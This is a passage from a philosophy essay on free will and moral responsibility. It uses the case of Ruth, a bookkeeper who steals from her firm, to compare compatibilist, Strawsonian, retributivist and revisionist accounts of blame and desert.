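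Michael Fara, Kadri Vihvelin and others appeal to dispositions instead. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if dropped. Similarly, Ruth could have left the money alone if she had a disposition to act honestly when she tried to, even though she didn't try on Friday. Dispositions also help with cases that defeat Moore's account, such as Lewis's example of a stammerer who can say a word but fails when he tries too hard. Lewis outlined a different proposal shortly before he died, but never developed it. He suggested that people are able to do something when no obstacle prevents them, and by an obstacle he meant something that would stop them and would still be there if things were a little different.

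These accounts explain well enough what Ruth had that a prisoner in a locked cell lacks. But an incompatibilist can grant that she had the disposition and still deny that she could have exercised it, given everything that was true on Friday morning. In the same way, the packed glass is fragile but can't break while it stays in the foam.

### Frankfurt: responsibility without alternatives

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility does not require alternatives. In a version of his example adapted to Ruth, a neurosurgeon named Black wants her to steal and has secretly put a device in her brain. If she shows any sign of deciding against the theft, Black will use the device to make her decide to steal. She shows no such sign and steals for her own reasons, so Black does nothing. It seems she could not have decided otherwise, but Black's presence does not excuse her, since it had no effect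 on what she did.

Critics ask how Black knows what the person is about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees her decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will not agree that she is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, she could have decided otherwise up to the last moment. Defenders have built more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma. Those who rely on dispositions can object to the example for a different reason. Beebee and colleagues explain that the person plausibly keeps the disposition to decide otherwise, and Black only stands ready to block it, like the foam around the glass.

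Even if Frankfurt is right about alternatives, his example does not show that Ruth is the source of what she does. Pereboom agrees that she can be responsible without alternatives, but he denies that anyone is responsible in the basic desert sense if determinism is true.

Frankfurt's positive account, from 1971, concerns how a person's desires are organised. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt gives most weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to move them to act. An addict may crave a drug but not want the craving to move him to act. If it does, he does not take the drug of his own free will. Another addict may be just as unable to resist but be glad of his craving. Frankfurt holds that this addict takes the drug of his own free will and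 may be responsible for taking it.

Gary Watson asked why the higher desire should have this authority. It is only another desire, and the person might have a third-order desire to be rid of it. Frankfurt replied that a person can identify with a desire decisively, or wholeheartedly, so that no further question arises for her. That may describe how it feels to be settled in one's desires, but it doesn't address where they came from. Someone else could have implanted the entire hierarchy, a possibility that Pereboom uses in his manipulation argument.

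### Fischer and Ravizza: guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza include the person's history in their account. *Responsibility and Control* (1998) describes a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. Sally steers to the right. Had she tried to go left, the instructor would have taken over and steered right. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she did guide it. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and argue that it is the kind of control that responsibility requires. They can therefore accept van Inwagen's conclusion about alternatives.

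A person has guidance control over an act when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately reasons-responsive. "Mechanism" here means the process that actually leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. Black's device is not part of the process that led to Ruth's theft, so we test her responsiveness by asking how her deliberation would have worked with different reasons and without his interference.

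Fischer and Ravizza require more of a person's ability to recognise reasons than of her ability to act on them. She must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. If she would see a 10 per cent chance of getting caught as a reason not to steal, she should see a 50 per cent chance as a stronger one. Her ability to act on reasons is enough if, in at least one possible situation where the same mechanism operates and she has sufficient reason to do otherwise, she does otherwise for that reason. They defend this weak requirement by claiming that a mechanism that can react to one incentive to do otherwise can react to any.

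She makes the mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, normally while growing up. She learns that her choices affect the world and accepts that other people may fairly resent or thank her for them. These beliefs must also be based on her evidence in an appropriate way, a condition meant to exclude someone who has them only because a neurosurgeon implanted them.

The claim about incentives is doubtful. Mele describes an agoraphobic man who would not leave his house even for his daughter's wedding next door, but would leave if the house were on fire. His response to a fire shows that he can react to one reason for going out, but hardly that he could have gone to the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a fire triggers a different mechanism, but they have no general rule for telling mechanisms apart.

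### List: alternatives at the level of agents

The philosopher Christian List thinks compatibilists should keep real alternatives as a requirement for free will. He says free will requires intentional agency (acting on beliefs, desires and intentions), alternative possibilities, and causal control by the agent's intentional states. In *Mechanical Choices*, List (2023) argues that all three can exist in a deterministic physical world.

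The difficult one is alternative possibilities. Many arrangements of particles can realise the same psychological state. Suppose that two arrangements of Ruth's brain and surroundings, p₁ and p₂, would give her the same beliefs and desires on Friday morning. The laws lead from p₁ to the theft and from p₂ to her working honestly. Her psychological state then has two possible futures, even though each physical state has only one. List says that physical determinism is therefore compatible with "agential indeterminism". He adds that the social sciences can't explain voting or shopping without assuming that people choose between options. In his view, we should believe in whatever our best explanations need if it is consistent with the rest of science. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, he accuses van Inwagen of confusing the physical level with the level of agents.

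Cyr and Gilley object that Ruth's psychological state was in fact realised by p₁, so she had only one future. They imagine a video game whose player thinks that two outcomes are possible, although the code being run leads to only one. If the player learned the code, she would conclude that she had never had an alternative. List would answer that it is arbitrary to treat the lower level as the only real one. But even if he is right, he faces the same problem of luck as libertarians, because nothing in Ruth's psychological state accounts for which of the two futures occurs.

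Bondi Knowles also criticises List, but he thinks there is a better reason not to hold every physical detail fixed. Every claim about what someone could have done holds some facts fixed and lets others vary. Our ignorance of the details can't be the reason for leaving them out, since knowing little about Ruth's neurons does not make her free. His reason comes from how excuses work. "Anyone would have done the same in those circumstances" is a good excuse, but "anyone exactly like me would have done the same" is not. He concludes that when we ask whether Ruth could have acted differently, we should hold her external circumstances fixed and let her desires and values vary. This seems right about excuses, but a sceptic will reply that Ruth did not choose her desires and values either.

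### Four people who took the money

Suppose three other people each take money from Ruth's firm. Owen lives above the office, walks downstairs in his sleep and drops the cash box into a canal. Dana has a severe opioid addiction and takes the cash to buy drugs. Priya takes it because a man is holding her son and threatens to hurt him unless she does. The three positive accounts give the following results in these cases.

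| | Frankfurt | Fischer and Ravizza | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who planned the theft | Acts freely if she wants her desire for the car to move her | Responsible | Acts freely |
| Owen, who was asleep | Does not act freely | Not responsible | Does not act freely |
| Dana, who is addicted | Acts freely only if she wants her craving to move her | Responsible if she would have stopped for some good reason | Does not act freely if she is under a compulsion |
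| Priya, who is under threat | Acts freely if she wants her concern for her son to move her | Responsible, though not to blame | Acts freely, since she could have refused |

All the accounts excuse Owen. A shout might have stopped him, but only by waking him, and a different mechanism would then have been at work. All of them also hold Ruth responsible, as long as she is content with her motives. If she despised her greed while she acted on it, she would resemble the unwilling addict on Frankfurt's account. Most people would still blame her almost as much, and Fischer and Ravizza's account fits that judgment better. It can hold her responsible despite her shame because she waited for a Friday when the owner was away, which suggests that his presence would have stopped her.

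The accounts disagree most about Dana. Frankfurt's verdict depends on her attitude to her craving, even if she could not have resisted it whatever her attitude. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she may be responsible if she would have left the cash alone with a police officer in the room. This is the same problem that the agoraphobic raised. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says that people who act out of compulsion do not meet his conditions, but it is unclear which condition Dana fails. She wanted the drug, believed that the office held enough cash, and acted accordingly. Someone explaining her behaviour would naturally describe her as choosing among options. List may have to say that alternatives, or control over them, come in degrees.

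None of the accounts excuses Priya by denying that she acted freely. List's discussion of Martin Luther suggests why. Luther reportedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church, and List takes this to mean that he could not have done otherwise without abandoning his values. Priya could have refused in the same sense, though the consequences would have been terrible. Her defence is that she was right to pay the man with someone else's money, or at least that nobody could reasonably have expected her to refuse. Bondi Knowles's approach is closer to what people would say in her defence, because it focuses on the threat rather than her character.

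### The free will worth wanting

Daniel Dennett argued that distinctions like these are why people care about free will. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he asked which varieties of free will are worth wanting. People want to be able to foresee trouble, think about what to do and change course when they have reason to, and they want others to treat them as able to do so. Mechanism is compatible with all of this. List illustrates the point with a judge who distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether the offender could have suspended the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed her character. That requirement would excuse Ruth, Owen, Dana and Priya alike, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

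Dennett is right that a useful concept of free will has to separate Ruth from Owen. His concept may not be the one people had all along, and critics accuse compatibilists of changing the subject. The argument also leaves out desert, because a distinction can justify treating two people differently without showing that either deserves to suffer. Ruth's employer has good reason to dismiss her and to buy Owen a lock for his bedroom door, but both reasons concern future consequences.

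List, who firmly believes in free will, accepts much of this worry. He criticises the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends retributive punishment on compatibilist grounds. Moore says roughly that Ruth could have done otherwise if she would have acted differently had she chosen to, and would have chosen differently had she wanted to badly enough. List answers that both claims can be true even if she could not have wanted to badly enough, so they are too weak to support basic desert. He also denies that his own stronger alternatives justify retribution. Someone who does wrong owes an apology and should try to put things right, but List sees no reason why it should also be good in itself for the state to harm her.

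Compatibilists who believe in desert reply that it must have some basis, and that Ruth's knowing misuse of her capacities is what people point to when they say she deserves blame. The definition of basic desert refers to what she did and understood, not to the origin of her character. Sceptics who add that she must be the ultimate source of her character need to argue for it, especially since indeterminism would not obviously make her that source either. A more cautious compatibilist can add that deserving blame is much less than deserving prison, and that perhaps Ruth deserves only the owner's anger and her own guilt.

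This reply shifts some of the burden back to the sceptic. It is most convincing about guilt, since it would be strange for Ruth to understand what she did and feel nothing. But guilt is painful, so even here we have to ask whether she deserves to suffer. The all-knowing judge who deals with people after their deaths would see that Ruth had the capacities compatibilists describe and that Owen, asleep, could not use them. To justify making Ruth even slightly worse off for what she did, the judge would still need a moral principle that people who misuse such capacities ought to suffer, and an account of the capacities does not supply one.

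## Reactive attitudes: responsibility without a metaphysical foundation

In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture given in 1962, Strawson (1963) argues that blame needs no such principle. He tries to reconcile two groups of philosophers, whom he calls optimists and pessimists. Optimists hold that blame and punishment still have a point even if determinism is true, usually because they regulate behaviour in useful ways. An optimist would prosecute Ruth to deter other bookkeepers. He would agree that she is to blame only if she acted freely, but by "freely" he would mean only that she knew what she was doing and that nobody forced her. Pessimists reply that useful effects are the wrong sort of reason to blame Ruth. They think she must really deserve the blame, and that she can deserve it only if determinism is false.

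Strawson thinks the pessimist is right that the optimist's account leaves something out, but wrong about what it is. He thinks the missing part is how people feel when others treat them well or badly. We know that people have these feelings whether or not determinism is true.

### What resentment responds to

If someone treads on our hand, it may hurt as much whether he slipped while trying to help us or did it out of contempt. But we resent the contempt in a way that we don't resent the slip. Strawson concludes that resentment responds to the quality of another person's will, the good will, ill will or indifference that their action shows. The owner resents Ruth because she treated him and his customers as if they didn't matter. A stranger who hears about the customers' deposits may feel indignant on their behalf, and Ruth may come to feel guilty. All three reactions express the same demand,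 that people show one another reasonable regard.

Some pleas, now called excuses, show that the offender met this demand after all. Strawson's examples include "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". Priya's plea that a man was threatening her son is an excuse. Customers who accept it will stop resenting her, but they will still expect her to treat them decently in future. Other pleas, now called exemptions, concern the person rather than the injury, for example that someone is only a child or that his behaviour is purely compulsive. If Dana's addiction amounts to compulsion, the owner may stop expecting regard from her, at least where the drug is concerned. Strawson also includes brief abnormal states, such as acting under post-hypnotic suggestion, and Owen's sleepwalking probably belongs with them.

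Exemptions lead us to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a person to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. He says we can fight such a person but not quarrel with him. We take the contrasting participant attitude towards people with whom we have ordinary relationships. We can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults for a while, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy, or to escape the strain of involvement.

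Many cases fall between the two attitudes. Parents gradually come to treat a growing child as responsible, and Strawson thinks it would be grotesque to say that the child's behaviour is gradually ceasing to be determined. If determinism is true, it is as true of adults as of toddlers. So determinism isn't why parents make allowances for a toddler.

### Three arguments for keeping the practice

Strawson asks whether a belief in determinism should lead us to take the objective attitude to everyone, all the time. His first reason for saying no is that we couldn't. Ordinary relationships involve being open to resentment and gratitude, and he finds it "practically inconceivable" that a general theory could end such relationships. Shaun Nichols similarly recalls in *After incompatibilism* (2007) that he had called himself a nihilist about responsibility for two decades before he noticed that he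 still treated his friends much as before.

However, sceptics need not ask for complete objectivity. Pereboom would replace resentment with attitudes such as disappointment and sorrow. Strawson plausibly argues that people who feel resentment, indignation or guilt will normally be capable of all three, but it doesn't follow that love would disappear along with them. And even if the owner can't help being furious with Ruth, he can decide what to do about it. Strawson regards our readiness to see offenders suffer as part of the same set of attitudes, but prison sentences are a matter of policy, which people can change without first changing what they feel.

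His second argument is that if we did have a choice, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. He adds that pessimists have never explained why indeterminism would make resentment rational, and the libertarians' trouble with luck supports this claim. But an appeal to gains and losses sounds a lot like optimism, and McGeer (2014) does read the lecture as avowedly consequentialist. Such an appeal is also a poor defence of desert. If resentment enriches most people's lives, that is a reason to keep it, but it doesn't show that Ruth deserves what other people's resentment does to her.

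Strawson's third argument is that the practice as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". We can ask whether the owner is being too hard on Ruth, but not whether human beings should have reactive attitudes at all. He compares the practice to induction, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which nobody chose or could give up. Philosophers disagree about how to classify the argument. D. Justin Coates thinks it is meant to show that the practice is legitimate, while De Mesel denies in *Are our moral responsibility practices justified?* (2018) that it provides a justification in Strawson's own sense.

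The comparison with induction seems weak. We can't test an alternative to induction without relying on induction, but we know what it is like to deal with people without resenting them. Strawson gives the example of a psychoanalyst who suspends moral reactions to a patient. We can therefore ask whether suspending these reactions more widely would be better, even if we could never suspend them completely.

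The third argument also doesn't stop pessimists from criticising blame by the practice's own standards. Paul Russell distinguishes pessimists who demand a justification for our having reactive attitudes at all from those who say that no instance of resentment is justified if determinism is true. He thinks the appeal to human nature answers only the first group.

### Would determinism excuse everyone?

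The second pessimist can use the generalisation objection. We excuse a man who was pushed into someone and hurt them, because he couldn't help it. If determinism means that nobody can help what they do, our own rules seem to excuse everyone.

Strawson anticipated something like this. He pointed out that determinism does not imply that people never know what they are doing, or that they always have good reasons for the injuries they cause. If no injury ever showed ill will, the reason would be universal goodwill, not determinism. He also said that determinism could not make everyone abnormal, because abnormality can't be universal.

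Rajendra Prasad found the flaw in this reply, as De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, recounts. The reply has the following form.

1. If one of the usual excuses or exemptions applies to someone, resenting them is inappropriate.
2. Determinism does not imply that any of these excuses or exemptions applies.
3. So determinism does not imply that resentment is inappropriate.

This argument is invalid, because determinism by itself might make resentment inappropriate. It becomes valid if we add the premise that only the usual excuses and exemptions can make resentment inappropriate, but the pessimist denies this premise. In 1995 Strawson accepted the criticism and called his own argument "either invalid or question-begging". Fischer later raised the related objection that Strawson's list of excuses already includes "He couldn't help it", so Strawson needs to show that determinism doesn't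 make this plea true of everyone.

Strawson's later answer was ordinary compatibilism. He agreed that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, but said that this ability requires only the absence of certain kinds of obstacle, such as compulsion or a lack of money or strength. He said that if a man failed to help someone because "it simply wasn't in his nature", we would not excuse him and would probably think worse of him. This matches how we talk, but De Mesel admits that Strawson's answer leaves him open to the usual objections to compatibilism, including the consequence argument.

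De Mesel thinks Strawson's distinctive contribution is to explain why we have the concept of responsibility at all. We have it because we care about the quality of other people's will. Compulsion and ignorance count as excuses because they affect what an action shows about that will, and acting from contempt would still differ from slipping by accident if determinism were true. This challenges the claim that determinism rules out every kind of responsibility. But a sceptic about basic desert can agree that Ruth showed contempt for the customers and still ask why she should suffer for it.

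R. Jay Wallace's *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) gives the most developed reply to the generalisation objection. Macnamara, in *Holding others responsible*, calls his account of holding someone responsible the most carefully explicated and influential, although she finds an awkwardness in it. Wallace says that to hold someone responsible is to hold them to moral demands and, when they break those demands, either to feel resentment or indignation or to think these feelings would be appropriate. On his view, people are responsible when it is fair to treat them this way.

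Wallace argues that moral obligations govern choices, so an excuse shows that the person did not make the kind of choice the obligation forbids. It does not have to show that they had no alternative. The man who was pushed, for example, did not choose to hurt anyone. An exemption shows that someone lacks what Wallace calls the powers of reflective self-control, the powers to grasp moral reasons and to govern one's behaviour by them. Determinism would not make Ruth's choice innocent or take away these powers, so neither our excuses nor our exemptions extend to her.

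An incompatibilist can reply, as with dispositions, that having these powers is not enough if Ruth could not have used them on that Friday. Wallace thinks fairness requires only the general power. He may be wrong about that, but he has still weakened the objection, which was supposed to follow from excuses that everyone already accepts. If he is right about how those excuses work, incompatibilists need a separate argument.

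Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, defends Strawson's quick remark that abnormality can't be the universal condition, which Strawson himself called facile. The remark looks like a play on words, since everyone could lack some important ability even if we then stopped calling the lack abnormal. Hieronymi's reading relies on determinism being a general thesis. Roughly, a society fits its demands to what its ordinary members can manage, and exempts those who fall outside the ordinary range. A condition that everyone shares can't put anyone outside that range. This explains well why we exempt some people and not others. Whether it makes the demands fair is less clear, since a sceptic thinks that ordinary members are no more able than anyone else to deserve suffering.

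### Natural but unfair

If a society's standards depend on what is ordinary in that society, they may be bad standards. In *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, Hieronymi (2024) acknowledges that Strawson's way of resisting scepticism seems to imply an objectionable relativism, and tries to defend him against the charge. The charge matters because prejudice can be ordinary in a society without being fair. Hostility to outsiders, for example, is widespread and hard to get rid of, and in some societies it has shaped nearly every relationship.

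Strawson can reply that the framework allows plenty of criticism. He warns that reactive attitudes are prone to self-deception and "unconscious sadism", and says we should modify them in light of what psychology discovers. If people resent a man with a profound intellectual disability for failing to meet a demand he can't understand, they are already breaking the ordinary rules about exemptions. We could also give up prejudice and still have friends, whereas Strawson thinks giving up all reactive attitudes would leave us isolated.

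Critics doubt that this kind of reform goes far enough. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) objects that we can make only piecemeal changes to the practice if we discount standpoints outside it. It draws on Charles Mills's idea of a "domination contract", under which cultural elites rule over everyone else. The people who suffer most from a practice may have had little say in its standards, so appealing to those standards may not help them much.

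The comparison with prejudice doesn't prove that resentment is unfair, because prejudice usually rests on false beliefs about its victims and resentment doesn't have to. But sceptics claim that resentment also rests on a false belief, that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Showing that resentment is natural doesn't test that claim, so we have to examine it directly.

### Which comes first, blame or responsibility?

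Most people would say that it is right to blame Ruth because she is responsible. According to De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, followers of Strawson often reverse this order, claiming that our practices of holding people responsible fix the facts about who is responsible. If they are right, it would be a mistake to look for some deeper fact about Ruth, such as an undetermined choice, before blaming her.

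Whether someone is responsible can't depend only on how their community reacts to them. Fischer and Ravizza imagine one community that resents people with profound intellectual disabilities and another that never holds women and minorities responsible. Both communities are making a mistake, which would be impossible if their reactions alone settled who was responsible.

In *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, Shoemaker (2017) defends a more careful version by comparing blame with humour. A ketchup bottle that makes a farting noise and Swift's *A Modest Proposal* are both funny, but it is hard to find anything they share except that amusement is a fitting response to both. Theories that define the funny without mentioning amusement run into counterexamples. For example, a Dalí painting is incongruous but may only baffle us, which counts against the theory that funny things are incongruous.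 Shoemaker concludes that something is funny because it merits amusement, and that what merits amusement depends ultimately on the human sense of humour. People can still misjudge what is funny because they are tired or depressed, or have a poor sense of humour.

Shoemaker says the same about anger. A person is blameworthy because anger at them is fitting, and no list of conditions that leaves out anger will cover every case. Requiring knowledge would excuse a workman who absent-mindedly throws slates off a roof, nearly hitting a passer-by. Requiring voluntary choice would excuse a man who laughs in the cinema whenever a husband beats his wife, since he doesn't choose to find it funny. Shoemaker and David Faraci surveyed people about JoJo, a character whose dictator father has brought him up to value cruelty, and who beats peasants on a whim. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated JoJo's blameworthiness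 at about 5 and that of a comparison character much like his father at about 6, so moral ignorance reduced blame only slightly. Shoemaker concedes that participants may not all have been thinking of the kind of blame that makes anger appropriate.

Patrick Todd doubts that explaining responsibility in terms of blame helps against libertarians. If being responsible depends on actually being blamed, the theory is implausible for the reason Fischer and Ravizza give. If it depends on blame being fitting, a libertarian can say that blame is fitting only when the wrongdoer's choice was undetermined. Wallace's theory faces the same difficulty. He too explains being responsible in terms of when it is appropriate to hold people responsible, but he thinks that appropriateness depends on fairness, and incompatibilists can argue that determinism makes blame unfair.

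Shoemaker's theory has a better answer, because it makes the fit of anger depend on human sensibilities, and most of us feel angry at thieves without wondering about the laws of physics. But Heyndels and De Mesel find problems with the theory in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*. One of them, which De Mesel describes in a later paper, is that we explain why we don't blame someone by saying "She didn't know". It seems more natural to say that her ignorance makes her not responsible, and that anger is therefore unfitting.

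Blame is controversial because it can hurt people such as Ruth. The comparison with humour also leaves this out, since laughter can't hurt a joke. Metapsychology's *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of an earlier book by Shoemaker, raises the objection that anger may fit a slight even though the person who gave it, lacking free will, does not deserve anger. Shoemaker answers that whether a reaction is appropriate is separate from how severe a reaction someone deserves, and he allows that the second question might involve free will. This is a large concession, because even if he is right that anger at Ruth is fitting, we still don't know whether she deserves any suffering.

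### Nichols: anger as a starting point

Nichols, the former nihilist, defends deserved suffering more directly. In *Bound* (2015), he accepts that ordinary thinking about free will includes a mistaken belief in undetermined choice, but argues that we can drop this belief and leave blame almost unchanged. The review of *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his position as a defence of moral anger and of retributivism, the view that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to.

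May explains in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Bound* that Nichols thinks retributivism is widespread, grounded in anger and "inferentially basic", meaning that people don't infer it from any other belief. Nichols therefore denies that it needs support from a further principle, and he sees no reason to reject a moral belief just because it comes from an emotion. According to Metapsychology, Nichols sees retributivism as a primitive attitude that we can neither justify nor give up.

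Nichols also denies that accepting determinism would make anger fade. People often feel less angry with Robert Harris, a Californian murderer, when they read how terribly his family abused him as a child. Nichols thinks a vivid picture of Harris as a victim temporarily distracts them from what he did. An abstract belief in determinism supplies no such picture. Nichols adds that sadness about wrongdoing could not replace anger, because it does not motivate people to retaliate.

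To show why retaliation matters, Nichols draws on public-goods experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In a version they published in 2002, 240 students played in groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money per round and could put any amount of it into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each member, including those who had contributed nothing. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 units. But if one student contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything, he ended with 44 and they ended with 24.

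In half the rounds, students could then pay to punish one another. Each unit a student spent on punishment took three from the other person. The experimenters changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice, which meant a punisher could not expect to benefit if the other person behaved better later. About 84 per cent of the students still punished someone at least once, and most of the punishment was directed at people who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose over the rounds that allowed punishment and fell over those that did not. When Fehr and Gächter asked how the students would feel about someone who contributed far less than the others in the group, most reported strong anger.

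Researchers have traditionally taken punishment in one-off encounters as evidence of a desire for retribution, since the punisher won't meet the offender again and so can't benefit from deterring them. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions that inference. The doubt has some basis, because the punished students went on to play with other people, and a punisher might have wanted to teach them a lesson for those people's benefit.

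The experiments support the claim that anger helps people cooperate. In *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, Quigley (2024) similarly argues, on evolutionary grounds, that cooperative societies probably could not survive without backward-looking attitudes. But defending anger by its effects is the optimist's kind of argument, which Strawson thought left out what we mean by desert. Nichols can avoid relying on those effects by treating retributivism as basic. A sceptic will then ask why we should trust a basic attitude that favours hurting people, especially when the stakes are several years of Ruth's life rather than a few units of a student's money.

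## Revisionism: changing the concept and keeping the practice

Manuel Vargas agrees with the sceptics that an attitude can be natural and still need justifying. His example is Dave, who feels jealous whenever his wife spends time with male friends and tries to limit how often she sees them. Dave may never get rid of the feeling, but he can decide that he shouldn't act on it. A follower of Strawson can answer that Dave is criticising one way of expressing jealousy, not jealousy itself. Vargas thinks the whole practice of praising and blaming needs a justification, and that it has one even though most people are wrong about what free will is.

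### Two questions about responsibility

Vargas separates two questions that philosophers usually answer together: how people do think about responsibility (the diagnostic question) and how they ought to think about it (the prescriptive question). His diagnosis, which surveys of ordinary people can test, is incompatibilist. In *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency* (Vargas 2006), he starts from the assumption that common sense conflicts with determinism in some deep way, and says that a plausible picture of the world is unlikely to support common sense.

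People think free will is an undetermined power to choose, and we have no reason to believe in such a power. To conclude from this that nobody has free will, eliminativists need a further premise, that nothing less than this power could make blame appropriate. As the whale shows, people can be wrong about what something is without being wrong that it exists. Vargas makes the same point about morality with Friedrich, who believes that God's commands make actions right or wrong and then loses his faith. Friedrich could decide that nothing is wrong any more, or he could decide that he had been mistaken about what makes cruelty wrong and go on objecting to it.

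These examples show that revision is possible, but they don't show that free will is more like the whale than like witchcraft. Friedrich still has to find a reason for thinking cruelty wrong in a world without God. Vargas likewise has to find a reason for blaming Ruth that doesn't depend on libertarian free will, so his case against elimination is only as good as his positive theory. (Whether the thing he ends up defending still deserves the name "free will" is a separate question, about how words refer.)

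### Between compatibilism and hard incompatibilism

The owner of Ruth's firm might say, "She could have left that money alone whatever was going on in her brain, and that's why she deserves this." An ordinary compatibilist would try to show that he is right if we understand "could have" properly. Vargas would say that the owner has no good reason to think Ruth had that power, but that he may blame her on other grounds. Pereboom would agree about the mistake but conclude that the owner should stop thinking she deserves to suffer.

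Vargas can therefore admit that arguments for incompatibilism are persuasive about responsibility as people ordinarily understand it. He is still a compatibilist in that he thinks people can be responsible in a deterministic world. He differs from other compatibilists mainly in what he accepts as evidence. They usually defend a theory by showing that it fits our considered judgements about cases. According to *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility* (McCormick 2013), Vargas thinks these judgements may not show what responsibility is, and that we have no good reason to think they ever do. So he can't defend his own theory by showing that it matches them.

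Strawson's view is closer to revisionism, since he also asked what human life would gain or lose without the reactive attitudes. *Responsibility and the Aims of Theory* (Vargas 2004) develops a revisionist version of his approach and concedes to incompatibilists that compatibilists may not fully capture common sense.

### How much to revise

In *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility* (2005), Vargas describes revisionism as the idea that some part of our practices, our attitudes or our concept of responsibility needs to change. A revisionist might want courts to stop sending people like Ruth to prison, her employer to resent her less, or both to give up a false belief about her powers. Vargas is mainly concerned with the concept, and he distinguishes three grades of revision.

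Weak revision corrects only what people say. If the owner admits, when pressed, that by "she could have done anything" he meant that nobody forced her, he needs to change his wording but not his belief. Strong revision is another name for elimination. Vargas defends moderate revision, which gives up something people really believe but keeps most of the practice built around it.

Two standards determine what a revision keeps. The first is naturalistic plausibility, which Vargas thinks libertarian theories lack. The second is normative adequacy, which requires a revised concept to justify a sizable part of our existing practices, attitudes and beliefs, and to fit the other norms we have reason to accept. McCormick explains that this justification involves two questions. The external question is whether anything justifies praising and blaming people at all. The internal question is whether our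 usual judgements track features of people that matter. A theory that defended blame in general but couldn't explain why we excuse Owen, who took the cash box in his sleep, would answer only the external question.

Vargas thinks revisionism is most useful where intuitions are deadlocked. One of his examples is Octavio, who sometimes wants to whistle at women in the street but always suppresses the urge. One day a neurosurgeon secretly gives him a desire to whistle and a higher-order desire to act on it, and he whistles. Frankfurt's early account implies that Octavio is responsible, but most people would probably excuse him. Vargas points out that reactions to such cases may depend on what someone believes about personal identity, or on whether the surgeon has replaced Octavio's faculties or only given him new desires. He concludes that a person's history sometimes matters to whether they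 are a responsible agent, but less often than we might think.

### How blame cultivates agency

Vargas calls the theory in *Building Better Beings* (2013) the agency cultivation model. He argues that praise and blame are justified as a system because the system makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them.

The process begins with pressure from outside. At six, Ruth took a classmate's pencils, her teacher was cross with her, and she stopped taking things because she wanted to stay out of trouble. After enough corrections like this, she left other children's pencils alone because they belonged to other children, even when nobody was watching. The norm had begun to affect her decisions, but the process worked only in part. As an adult, she took customers' deposits even though she knew the money belonged to them.

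The owner doesn't have to ask whether his anger will improve Ruth. A football referee awards a penalty because a defender committed a foul, even if the rule exists because penalties make football a better game. Similarly, the owner blames Ruth because of what she did, while the good effects of blame justify the practice his anger is part of.

For Vargas, someone is a proper target of blame only if they have both self-directed agency and free will. Self-directed agency includes having beliefs and desires and being able to make plans and carry them out. Free will is the capacity to recognise and respond to moral considerations. He interprets this capacity broadly, so people may exercise it by responding to a nagging feeling or to a sense of what someone else is going through, without knowing that they are responding to anything moral.

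> A person who failed to respond to a moral consideration had the capacity to respond to it if and only if they would have responded to it in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations.

Fischer and Ravizza's test requires the person to act differently in at least one possible situation. A test based on the proportion of situations in which the person would act differently can be much more demanding, and that proportion can change when the person's surroundings change.

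### The same clerk on two evenings

Vargas doubts that the capacity for moral agency is a fixed, general power. On his view, it depends on the circumstances as well as the person, much as the ability to read a road sign depends on the light as well as the driver's eyes.

In an invented example, Tom answers the phone and sends out invoices at Ruth's firm. A customer rings to say that the firm has charged her twice. She says in a flat voice that she can manage until someone sorts it out, but she has no money left for heating. If she rings on an ordinary Tuesday, Tom has time to listen. Across ten versions of that Tuesday that differ in small ways, such as what she says first or what Tom had for lunch, he hears that something is wrong in nine and arranges a refund the same day. If she rings on the last night of the financial year, Tom has 300 invoices to send by midnight, a second phone is ringing,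 and he has hardly slept. Across ten versions of that night, he notices her distress in one and tells her to put it in writing in the other nine.

Tom has the same character and values on both days, and he hears the same words. Someone who regards free will as a general power would say that he had it both times and failed to use it the second time. On Vargas's account, Tom probably lacked the capacity that night, so he isn't to blame for what he missed. But he may be to blame for something earlier. Vargas points out that we trace a drunk driver's responsibility back to when he started drinking, and we can do the same for Tom if he left the invoices until the last night out of laziness. If the owner gave him all 300 that afternoon, the owner bears more of the responsibility.

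Vargas calls the circumstances that support this kind of agency "moral ecology." If agency depends on such circumstances, we can make people better moral agents by changing their surroundings as well as by blaming them. He relates moral ecology to implicit bias in a 2017 essay, and he discusses blaming people who live under oppression in one from 2018. He thinks it is callous to treat oppression as never relevant to blame, but disrespectful to treat it as always an excuse.

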